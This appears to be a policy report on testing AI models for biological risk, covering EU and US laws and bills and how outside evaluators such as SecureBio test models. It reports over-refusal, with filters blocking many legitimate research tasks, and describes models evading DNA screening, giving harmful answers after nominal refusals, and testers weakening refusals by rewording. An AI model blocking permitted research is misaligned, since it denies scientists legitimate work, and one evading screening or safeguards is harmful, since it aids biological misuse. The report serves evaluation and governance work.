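Biological tools have so far been hard to use without training, because many have no simple interface and users have to prepare data, choose settings and fix errors. This difficulty has kept Sandbrink's worry about beginners partly separate from his worry about design tools. Agents can now do some of the work of running these tools. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, finds that improvements in coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology.

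Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, gave agents based on seven leading language models 61 questions about which biological tool suited a given job, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Many of the models scored about 80% on questions about what a tool does, but all of them did worse on a separate set of questions that described a realistic design goal.

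The team then asked the agents to operate two tools that the index rates as high priority. One predicts which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, and the other designs proteins. The agents could often carry out the basic steps, but most did not do so consistently. Many failures came from mishandled data or errors in working without supervision. Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help.

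These tasks were simpler than a real design project, which would involve many more steps, including filtering the results. Lee and colleagues also did not check whether any of the designed proteins would work. The agents' partial success shows that they can get a beginner started with such tools, but not that the beginner could finish. The leading closed models refused many of the riskier requests, or filters outside the models blocked them, so their scores on those requests partly reflect their safeguards.

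Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that testing a chatbot and a protein model separately may miss abilities they have together. A chatbot may know a lot of biology but be unable to design a protein, while a protein model can produce designs that a beginner wouldn't know how to request. Righetti and colleagues add that agents may help people alter existing tools, as in the Evo 2 experiment, or build new ones. They find that most leading developers check whether their models give dangerous biological information or help users run biological tools, but don't seem to test systematically whether their models help users alter or build these tools.

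If agents and tools need to be tested in combination, seven agents and 57 tools make 399 pairs, and each new agent adds another 57. Testing only the 13 red tools would reduce the total to 91. A tool can also become more dangerous years after its release, without changing, because a better agent can run it. A single test before the tool's release would not detect that.

The most practical time for a combined test is probably the release of a new agent. The language models behind leading agents are large enough to exceed a general compute threshold, and their developers have release dates and safety staff. An outside evaluator could keep a standard set of biological tools and test each new agent with them. This would make the general threshold more useful for biology, since testing one large model could reveal risks from dozens of small ones. It would not protect against a new tool that comes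 out between agent releases, or one so capable that an expert could misuse it without help.

### Who could test academic and open-source models

Those tools would need separate testing. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release, but developers did so for fewer than 2.5% of releases, according to figures Righetti and colleagues cite. Evo 2 and ESM3 were among the exceptions. A university group may publish a model alongside a paper without having a safety team or the money to hire an evaluator. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) identified decentralised, non-commercial development as a difficulty for regulators.

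Public funders have the most obvious leverage over these groups. They could pay for a test as part of the grant and make testing a condition of release. CAISI could run the test, but Rivera notes that it may lack some of the biological expertise it needs. He therefore wants the defence, energy or health department to help it define the dangerous capabilities. He also suggests that the Energy Department's national laboratories host any models that prove too risky to release openly. Few academic groups could afford to run a controlled-access service themselves, and Rivera thinks most current tools don't need one.

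In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed that the government's AI institute monitor biological tools by regularly reviewing the scientific literature and talking to experts. The institute could review the literature without developers' cooperation, but it would often find a tool only after its release.

Testing every tool in full is impractical. SecureBio took 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, one team would need about 56 years to test all 1,131 tools in RAND's search, but less than eight months to test the 13 rated red. A narrow biological tool may take more or less time than a chatbot, but the difference is large enough to justify a quick rating on paper before any full test.

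A funder can set conditions only for the researchers it pays. The 57 leading tools come from 24 countries, so a testing rule attached to American grants would still allow many of them to be released untested.

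## What laws, orders and bills require

A law can cover anyone who offers a model in a country, wherever they trained it, so it can reach developers that a funder cannot. But as of December 2026, no law in force requires a model to pass an outside biological test before release. The European Union comes closest with its Code of Practice, which calls for outside testing before release. Signing the Code is voluntary, however, and companies that sign still decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit from 2028. The US government tests models before release only when their developers agree.

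The table separates three duties: testing the model before release, auditing whether the developer followed the law and its own procedures, and publishing the developer's own results.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | Covers biology? | Duty, and who carries it out | Before release? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Yes | Test by the developer and, under the Code, by an outside evaluator | Yes | Developer decides whether the risk is acceptable; Commission can step in |
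| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Publication by the developer | Before or at release | No pass mark for release |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; voluntary | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | No | Test by federal agencies | Yes, for up to 30 days | No approval needed |
| CAISSI agreements | In force; voluntary | Developer's consent | Yes | Test by CAISSI | Often | Developer decides |
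| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yes | Publication by the developer | Before or at release | No pass mark for release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | More than 10^26 FLOP; for audits, also revenue above $500 million | Yes | Publication by the developer; audit by an outside body | Publication before or at release; audit yearly | Fines for violations; no pass mark for release |
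| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | More than 10^26 FLOP, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Yes | Publication, yearly audit and, for the largest companies, continuing outside assessment | Publication before or at release | Emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | Proposed | "Covered" models, under Commerce Department rules | Yes | Test by the National Security Agency | Yes, for 30 to 60 days | Developer must generally adopt the agency's recommendations |
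| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | More than 10^26 FLOP | As part of weapons risks in general | Evaluation programme at the Energy Department | Yes | No deployment without taking part |

### The European Union

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce any risks found. The Act doesn't specify who must do the testing, but one of its recitals mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives.

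The Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the firmer commitment. Companies can sign the Code as a way of complying with the Act. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, the Commission also draws on the Code when judging the methods of companies that haven't signed. Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Such a company hasn't promised to use an outside evaluator, but it may have to explain why it didn't use one.

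The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, and the first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It includes models that would make such weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive, which covers both of Sandbrink's concerns. A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Lighter tests are enough during development, so the developer's staff may use the model before any outsider has tested it.

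In a full assessment, both the developer's staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. A signatory to the Code can skip the outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. This exemption saves evaluators from testing every cheaper version of an old model, but a new flagship that outperforms its predecessors should not qualify.

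The exemption depends heavily on which benchmarks the developer uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 would have looked no more dangerous than o1 on the easier format of SecureBio's virology test, although o3's better general scores would still have ruled out the exemption. The Code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should help. But small gains could add up if each new model became the reference for the next.

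A signatory can also skip the outside test if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model. Few organisations can test for biological risk, so developers may have good reason to use this exception.

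The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. By comparison, SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and sending its final report.

Outside evaluators cannot veto a release. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It reports its actions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

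Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore impose an outside biological test on a developer that had avoided one. But it chooses when to use this power, and developers don't have to wait for it to examine each new model before release.

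The Commission has hired specialists to prepare for such work. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the AI Office as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it has a stake in how much testing the Commission wants.

GovAI argues that the current rules leave developers too much discretion over biological risk. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Most evaluations cover the standard public version of a model, but some companies run trusted-access programmes for approved users, which can change the biological risk. The AI Office has limited information about how companies respond to worrying findings before and after release.

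GovAI recommends evaluating trusted-access versions of models, reporting uplift in a standard format, and publishing evidence on how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse. It also wants companies to monitor biological risk after release, report incidents, and link each capability threshold to a named response. Naming the response in advance would make it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result. Some of GovAI's nine recommendations would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

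The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to a statement the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. They urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. As more models pass 10^25 FLOP, more companies will compete for the same few evaluators, and more will be able to say they found no evaluator.

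### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law uses training compute to determine which models it covers, although he had earlier objected to using compute this way. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

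SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes lighter duties than the bill Newsom vetoed, which fits Heim and Koessler's view that a crude trigger should carry light duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. The law does not require developers to let outsiders test their models.

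New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized". The firm sees them as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

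The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets two thresholds. Any developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The framework and audit requirements apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Developers above the revenue threshold must also summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all.

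Suppose a start-up with $200 million in yearly revenue releases the parameters of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In Illinois, it would have to publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, but it would not have to publish a biological risk assessment or hire an auditor. In the EU, the model would be far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the start-up's revenue would not exempt it. If the start-up had signed the Code, it would normally also need an outside evaluator.

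The Illinois auditor checks whether a large developer has met its duties under the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, and the auditor must examine its internal controls and report any material departures from the rules. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

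None of this requires the auditor to test a model. The auditor should notice if a company skipped outside biological tests it had promised, but would have little reason to object if the company had promised only in-house tests. The audit is also yearly, so a company could release a model in February and not be audited until December. The audit is better suited to finding faults in a company's controls, such as the missing filters on the contractors' platforms at Anthropic.

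Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a software reseller's summary, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company big enough to need an audit.

Under the Illinois law, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count as deployment. But large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

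### Which dangers and which models count

Illinois defines catastrophic risk much as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) does, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Because the Illinois law specifies the quality of the help, it might not cover a model that taught many beginners the basics. Developers' own lower thresholds mostly specify who gets the help, such as novices.

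The definition excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Because other foundation models don't count as sources, new releases don't raise the baseline this sets for uplift, and a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to what rival chatbots already reveal.

A developer could still argue that every fact in a dangerous answer appears in some published paper. A court might then have to decide whether an explanation tailored to a beginner is "substantially similar" to a dozen papers written for specialists.

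The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, refers instead to assistance with weapons "that is not publicly available". That wording could cover basic coaching as well as expert advice. The bill keeps the Illinois exclusion for public information, but leaves some doubt about whether help from a freely downloadable model would count as publicly available.

The Illinois law leaves out most biological AI models, however large they are. It covers only models that learn from broad data, are designed for general output and can do a wide range of tasks. A protein design tool wouldn't meet that description. A version of Evo 2 trained with a hundred times the compute would pass 10^26 FLOP but might still not be covered, because it works almost entirely with DNA sequences.

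In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) find the EU AI Act ambiguous on whether the duties for models with systemic risk apply to protein models such as ESM3. They examine which steps toward biological harm ESM3 could contribute to, and conclude that its developers should be required to assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission hasn't adopted this recommendation. It can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

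### Federal access by agreement

Since September 2026, official American texts have used "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". The new term doesn't mean that the models are more intelligent than people. The federal testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its full name now includes the new term, "Super Intelligence", and its abbreviation is CAISSI.

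CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In the first of these, made in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide access to major new models before and after release. These agreements cover biological risk, and the centre has also contracted SecureBio to develop biological evaluations. As of June 2026, Congress had never formally authorised the centre, so its future depended largely on whichever administration was in office.

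President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The final order expressly rules out using the arrangement to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

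A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models the order covers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly review of Washington policy. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are responsible for developing the benchmark (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The order might well cover a leading chatbot, since the most capable general models tend to be good at both programming and biology, but it would not cover a model that was unusually good at biology and poor at hacking.

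That month the government also imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable and another model, Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and that a legal technology company sued. Some developers might prefer a law that specified the test and the grounds for stopping a release, because it would give them more warning than decisions like these.

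The accord that several large AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and gives nobody the power to order a biological test. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models by agreement with their developers, and has no AI regulation to enforce.

### Bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It came out of a longer draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year.

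The bill sorts developers into three tiers. All developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The start-up in the Illinois example would need an audit under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI development.

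The verification organisation would go further than an Illinois auditor by judging whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them. It could run tests, since applicants for a licence must specify the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a continuing assessment and mentions no test that a developer must pass before each release.

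Under the bill, risk is acceptable if precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The principle is sensible but hard to apply to biology. The organisation would need to estimate the chance and scale of an attack, and Anterola and colleagues found that nobody had published good enough figures for the practical steps. A popular model's benefits would be easier to document, which could make almost any small and uncertain risk look acceptable.

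The bill gives verification organisations a strong reason to report problems. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

If a verification organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Developers could contest an order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which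 would probably rule out using export controls as the government did in June.

For an open-weight model, the order would have to come before release, but the bill would not make the developer wait for a verifier's opinion. The bill lists releasing a model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report. A developer that first offered the model only through its own website would therefore have to report on the risk again before or when it made the parameters public.

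Another flaw in the FRONTIER Act is that it would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would review the threshold at least every two years and take into account more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower it.

The American AI Security Act is closer to the proposed outside test before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would review the model again after any substantial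 modification.

A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The agency could therefore ask for a specific repair, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2 Astra in response to SecureBio's findings, without having to set a passing score that nobody knows how to justify. SecureBio spent 18 days on that model, which suggests that 30 days can be enough for an outside evaluation when the testers are ready.

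The NSA specialises in intelligence and cybersecurity, so it would probably need biologists from elsewhere in government. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released without review if the government had too few testers. A longer deadline for open-weight models would reduce that risk for releases that cannot be undone.

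Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different federal tester, the Energy Department, in September 2025. Their bill would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in the department's evaluation programme. The department's national laboratories already employ biologists. Senator Mark Warner has proposed giving the job to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed mandatory third-party testing in response to the June executive order.

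None of these bills had become law by December 2026, and all of them will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, but any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte.

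Much of the difference between the original bill and Trahan's new version is in how they treat state laws. The original would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the original bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit under the original bill, but could keep it under the new version if the requirement is at least as strict as the federal one.

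## How an outside biological evaluation is carried out

Most of these laws and bills let the tester choose the method. Evaluators start from a threat, choose tasks relevant to it, and agree with the developer on access. They then try to bring out the model's full ability, run the tasks repeatedly, and compare the scores with those of human experts. Finally, they report to the developer and, if the agreement allows it, publish the results. SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a useful example because SecureBio published the test conditions and several problems with the test along with the scores.

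### From a threat to a set of tasks

A threat scenario specifies who the attacker is, how they would misuse biology and what they would need from a model. STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests, gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier. A test for that scenario should measure how well a model advises on laboratory technique. Developers often describe such scenarios in their safety policies, and the evaluator must then find tasks that fit them.

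Benchmarks that fit the threat poorly weaken every later result. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) criticize many benchmarks for missing the links between the steps of an attack, ignoring differences in attackers' skill, and leaving out non-biological steps. Benchmarks also often use harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents to avoid spreading sensitive information. The published literature on a stand-in can differ greatly from that on the dangerous agent, so a model's score on the first may not carry over to the second.

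The evaluator has to decide whether to test the model's ability or its safeguards. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses, while in an ability test refusals hide whether the model could have answered. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because it is much easier to remove their refusals than to add knowledge they lack.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the computing tasks in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) measure a model's ability. The prompts in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measure its safeguards. Other methods can measure either or both.

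| Instrument | What it measures | Size and format | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Ability to solve practical problems in virology laboratories | 322 questions with text and images | Experts scored about 22% |
| ABC-Bench | Ability to do three computing tasks that lead towards making a piece of DNA | Up to 10 variations of each task, done with software tools | Experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% |
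| BioTIER | Whether safeguards stop hazardous requests and let harmless ones through | 542 single prompts | None; experts decided which prompts a model should refuse |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | Help with the steps of a bacterial attack, with safeguards on or off | 1,010 open-ended prompts | None; experts rate each answer |
| Expert red-teaming | Ability and safeguards | Open conversation; about 22 hours for GPT-5.5 | The testers' own judgement |
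| Trial with participants | What people achieve with the model | Often only tens of people | A group with other resources |

### Tests of ability

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers virology methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question in the current version has four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

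Test-takers get a question right only if they judge every statement in it correctly, so scores look lower than they would on an ordinary exam. Someone who judged each statement by tossing a coin would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time. If an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the expert will get a six-statement question right only 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). At 90% per statement, this rises to 53%. An expert can therefore score 22% and still know the subject well, and a fairly small advantage on each statement can double the final score.

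SecureBio has built other tests on a similar pattern. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers agents that specialists consider especially open to misuse. In World Class Biology, the model instead writes its own answers to 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have.

ABC-Bench tests whether a model can carry out practical tasks, not just answer questions. In one task, the model divides a DNA sequence into fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join. In another, it tries to disguise fragments so that suppliers' screening doesn't recognise them. In the third, it programs a laboratory robot to join fragments. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible route to a hazardous sequence, but the three don't cover the whole route. A program checks the work against fixed criteria,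 which makes scoring fast and repeatable.

For the human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, who also had at least two years of Python programming. They paid $200 per finished task, banned AI assistance and checked screenshots to enforce the ban. Every model they tested outscored the median expert on all three tasks. But the baseline for each task used results from only 9 to 13 experts. The experts also spent 175 hours on about 36 submissions, close to the limit of five hours each, so they might have scored higher with more time.

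Liu and colleagues also checked the robot task in a real laboratory, using an OpenAI model and a standard commercial kit. An assistant described the set-up to the model, sent it photographs, and passed back any error messages. Using the model's program, the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The experiment doesn't validate the other two tasks, and a person still had to set up the robot.

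### Tests of safeguards

A model could pass a simple refusal test by refusing everything, but it would then be useless to biologists. BioTIER therefore includes 144 prompts that a model should answer, along with 398 that it should refuse for general users. Of the prompts to refuse, 249 concern potentially catastrophic misuse. The other 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit, and Marshall and colleagues suggest that verified scientists should get answers to those. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review.

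The boundary between the groups is a policy choice, so a low score may mean that a developer prefers a different one. BioTIER also tests each prompt separately, so it can show whether a model refuses a direct request but not whether a persistent user could get further over a long conversation.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards on longer tasks. They gave models 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in attached data, such as a protein sequence. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the legitimate tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

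The team separated refusals by the model from blocks by the company's outer filter. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself refused only 4%. Reporting only a total refusal rate would hide this difference. The pattern suggests that filters react to alarming words and miss hazards that only become apparent when someone analyses the data. The legitimate tasks still carried some risk of misuse, so refusing one isn't necessarily a mistake.

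### Expert judgement and human trials

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark uses open-ended prompts and has experts assess the answers, because some useful answers have no single correct form. In a pilot on an unnamed open model, 15 specialists in biology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety, and the likelihood that a user would accept them. The prompts also cover the non-biological parts of an attack, and Ackerman and colleagues designed them so that ordinary search tools would not supply the answers.

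Having specialists rate a model's answers gives a fuller picture than a multiple-choice score, but it takes much more work. Each specialist received roughly 200 to 400 answers, which works out to three to six ratings per answer. The ratings are also opinions about plans that nobody has tried, and the benchmark has no human score to compare with the model's.

In red-teaming, experts probe a model for harmful help and follow up on what they find. They can notice things that a fixed test would miss, such as a refusal that contains most of the answer. The results depend on who the testers are and how long they have, so red-teaming is a poor way to measure change from one model to the next.

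Only a trial with human participants and a comparison group measures uplift directly. Marshall and colleagues describe such trials as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Few evaluators could run one in the weeks before each release, so most pre-release assessments rely on quicker tests.

### Access and elicitation

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, versions saved at different points in its development, from 2 to 9 April 2026. That is six weekdays, compared with the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. OpenAI's outer filter for biological content was off throughout.

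The developer decides which version of the model is tested, when, and with which safeguards. If it changes the model after testing, the results may not apply to the released version. Turning the filter off helps testers measure a model's ability, but the model may still refuse because of its training. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused every attempt at the screening task in ABC-Bench, so their ability could not be measured. An evaluator can solve this only if the developer provides a version that refuses less.

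The evaluator then chooses the settings and tools. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on the later checkpoint at a very high reasoning setting. For the computing tasks, it supplied a programming environment and specialist software. GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes lost marks through simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a program.

A determined user could fix mistakes like that, so poor elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in their robot experiment. The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in simulation, probably because the assistant sent every error message back to the model until the program ran. In the simulation, the model had software to check its work but didn't always use it thoroughly.

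### Runs, scores and the "100th percentile"

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators repeat the test. SecureBio ran VCT at least ten times on GPT-5.5 and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%, or about 167 of the 322 questions. This was the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested.

The small margin is easy to misread. If a model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, the standard error from having a limited number of questions would be

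√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, about nine times the reported margin. The true figure is somewhat lower if the model's answers vary between runs, but 0.3 points is still too small to include this kind of uncertainty. It describes how consistently GPT-5.5 scored on these particular questions. A different set of 322 virology questions could easily have produced a score several points higher or lower.

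SecureBio places GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" of experts, meaning that it outscored every expert who took the test, but it got nearly half the questions wrong. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so one person's score can be based on only a few. SecureBio also reports the 100th percentile on World Class Biology, although one expert who answered only two questions scored at least as high as the model.

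GPT-5.5's percentile on VCT is good evidence that the model could advise a person who is already doing laboratory work, but it does not show that the model can do the work itself. VCT supplies a written problem, sometimes with an image, and a short list of possible answers. In a laboratory, someone has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong, decide what to check, and handle the materials well enough to repair it. A knowledge test also cannot show whether the model's advice would help a beginner finish the job.

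GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions. This is weak evidence about its safeguards, because the test excludes overtly hazardous material and a well-designed model could reasonably answer the questions. It wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at the ABC-Bench screening task. It also refused often on ABLE, a set of nine tasks on using biological AI models to design proteins, so SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability from the remaining attempts.

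Evaluators can score open answers with human graders, who are slow, or AI graders, which need checking. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested an AI grader on laboratory instructions from 11 models. In preliminary work, it matched human experts who used the same marking scheme, but the team wanted a more rigorous study before relying on it. Even a grader that follows the marking scheme exactly can give misleading scores if the scheme is poor, for example if it ignores whether the steps are in the right order.

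### What SecureBio found and left untested

Three biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. The models usually recognised risky requests and replied only in general terms. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much the models help beginners, but that experienced people might still benefit from research direction and guidance on design tools. In one exchange, GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. In another, it misread a paper and defended the mistake until the tester pointed it out.

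On ABLE, the model sometimes declined a request, suggested a safer alternative, and then gave an answer that also met the original goal. Counting every response that contained a refusal as safe would have overstated how well the safeguards worked. The testers could also sometimes weaken a refusal by rewording the request.

SecureBio did not systematically test whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attempt to bypass them, and said it was uncertain whether they would. It compared GPT-5.5's refusals on BioTIER with GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 had its filters on and GPT-5.5 did not, so the comparison could not show how the released product would behave. SecureBio also did not measure whether people did better in a laboratory with the model's help. It judged that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern, but did not give a pass or fail result.

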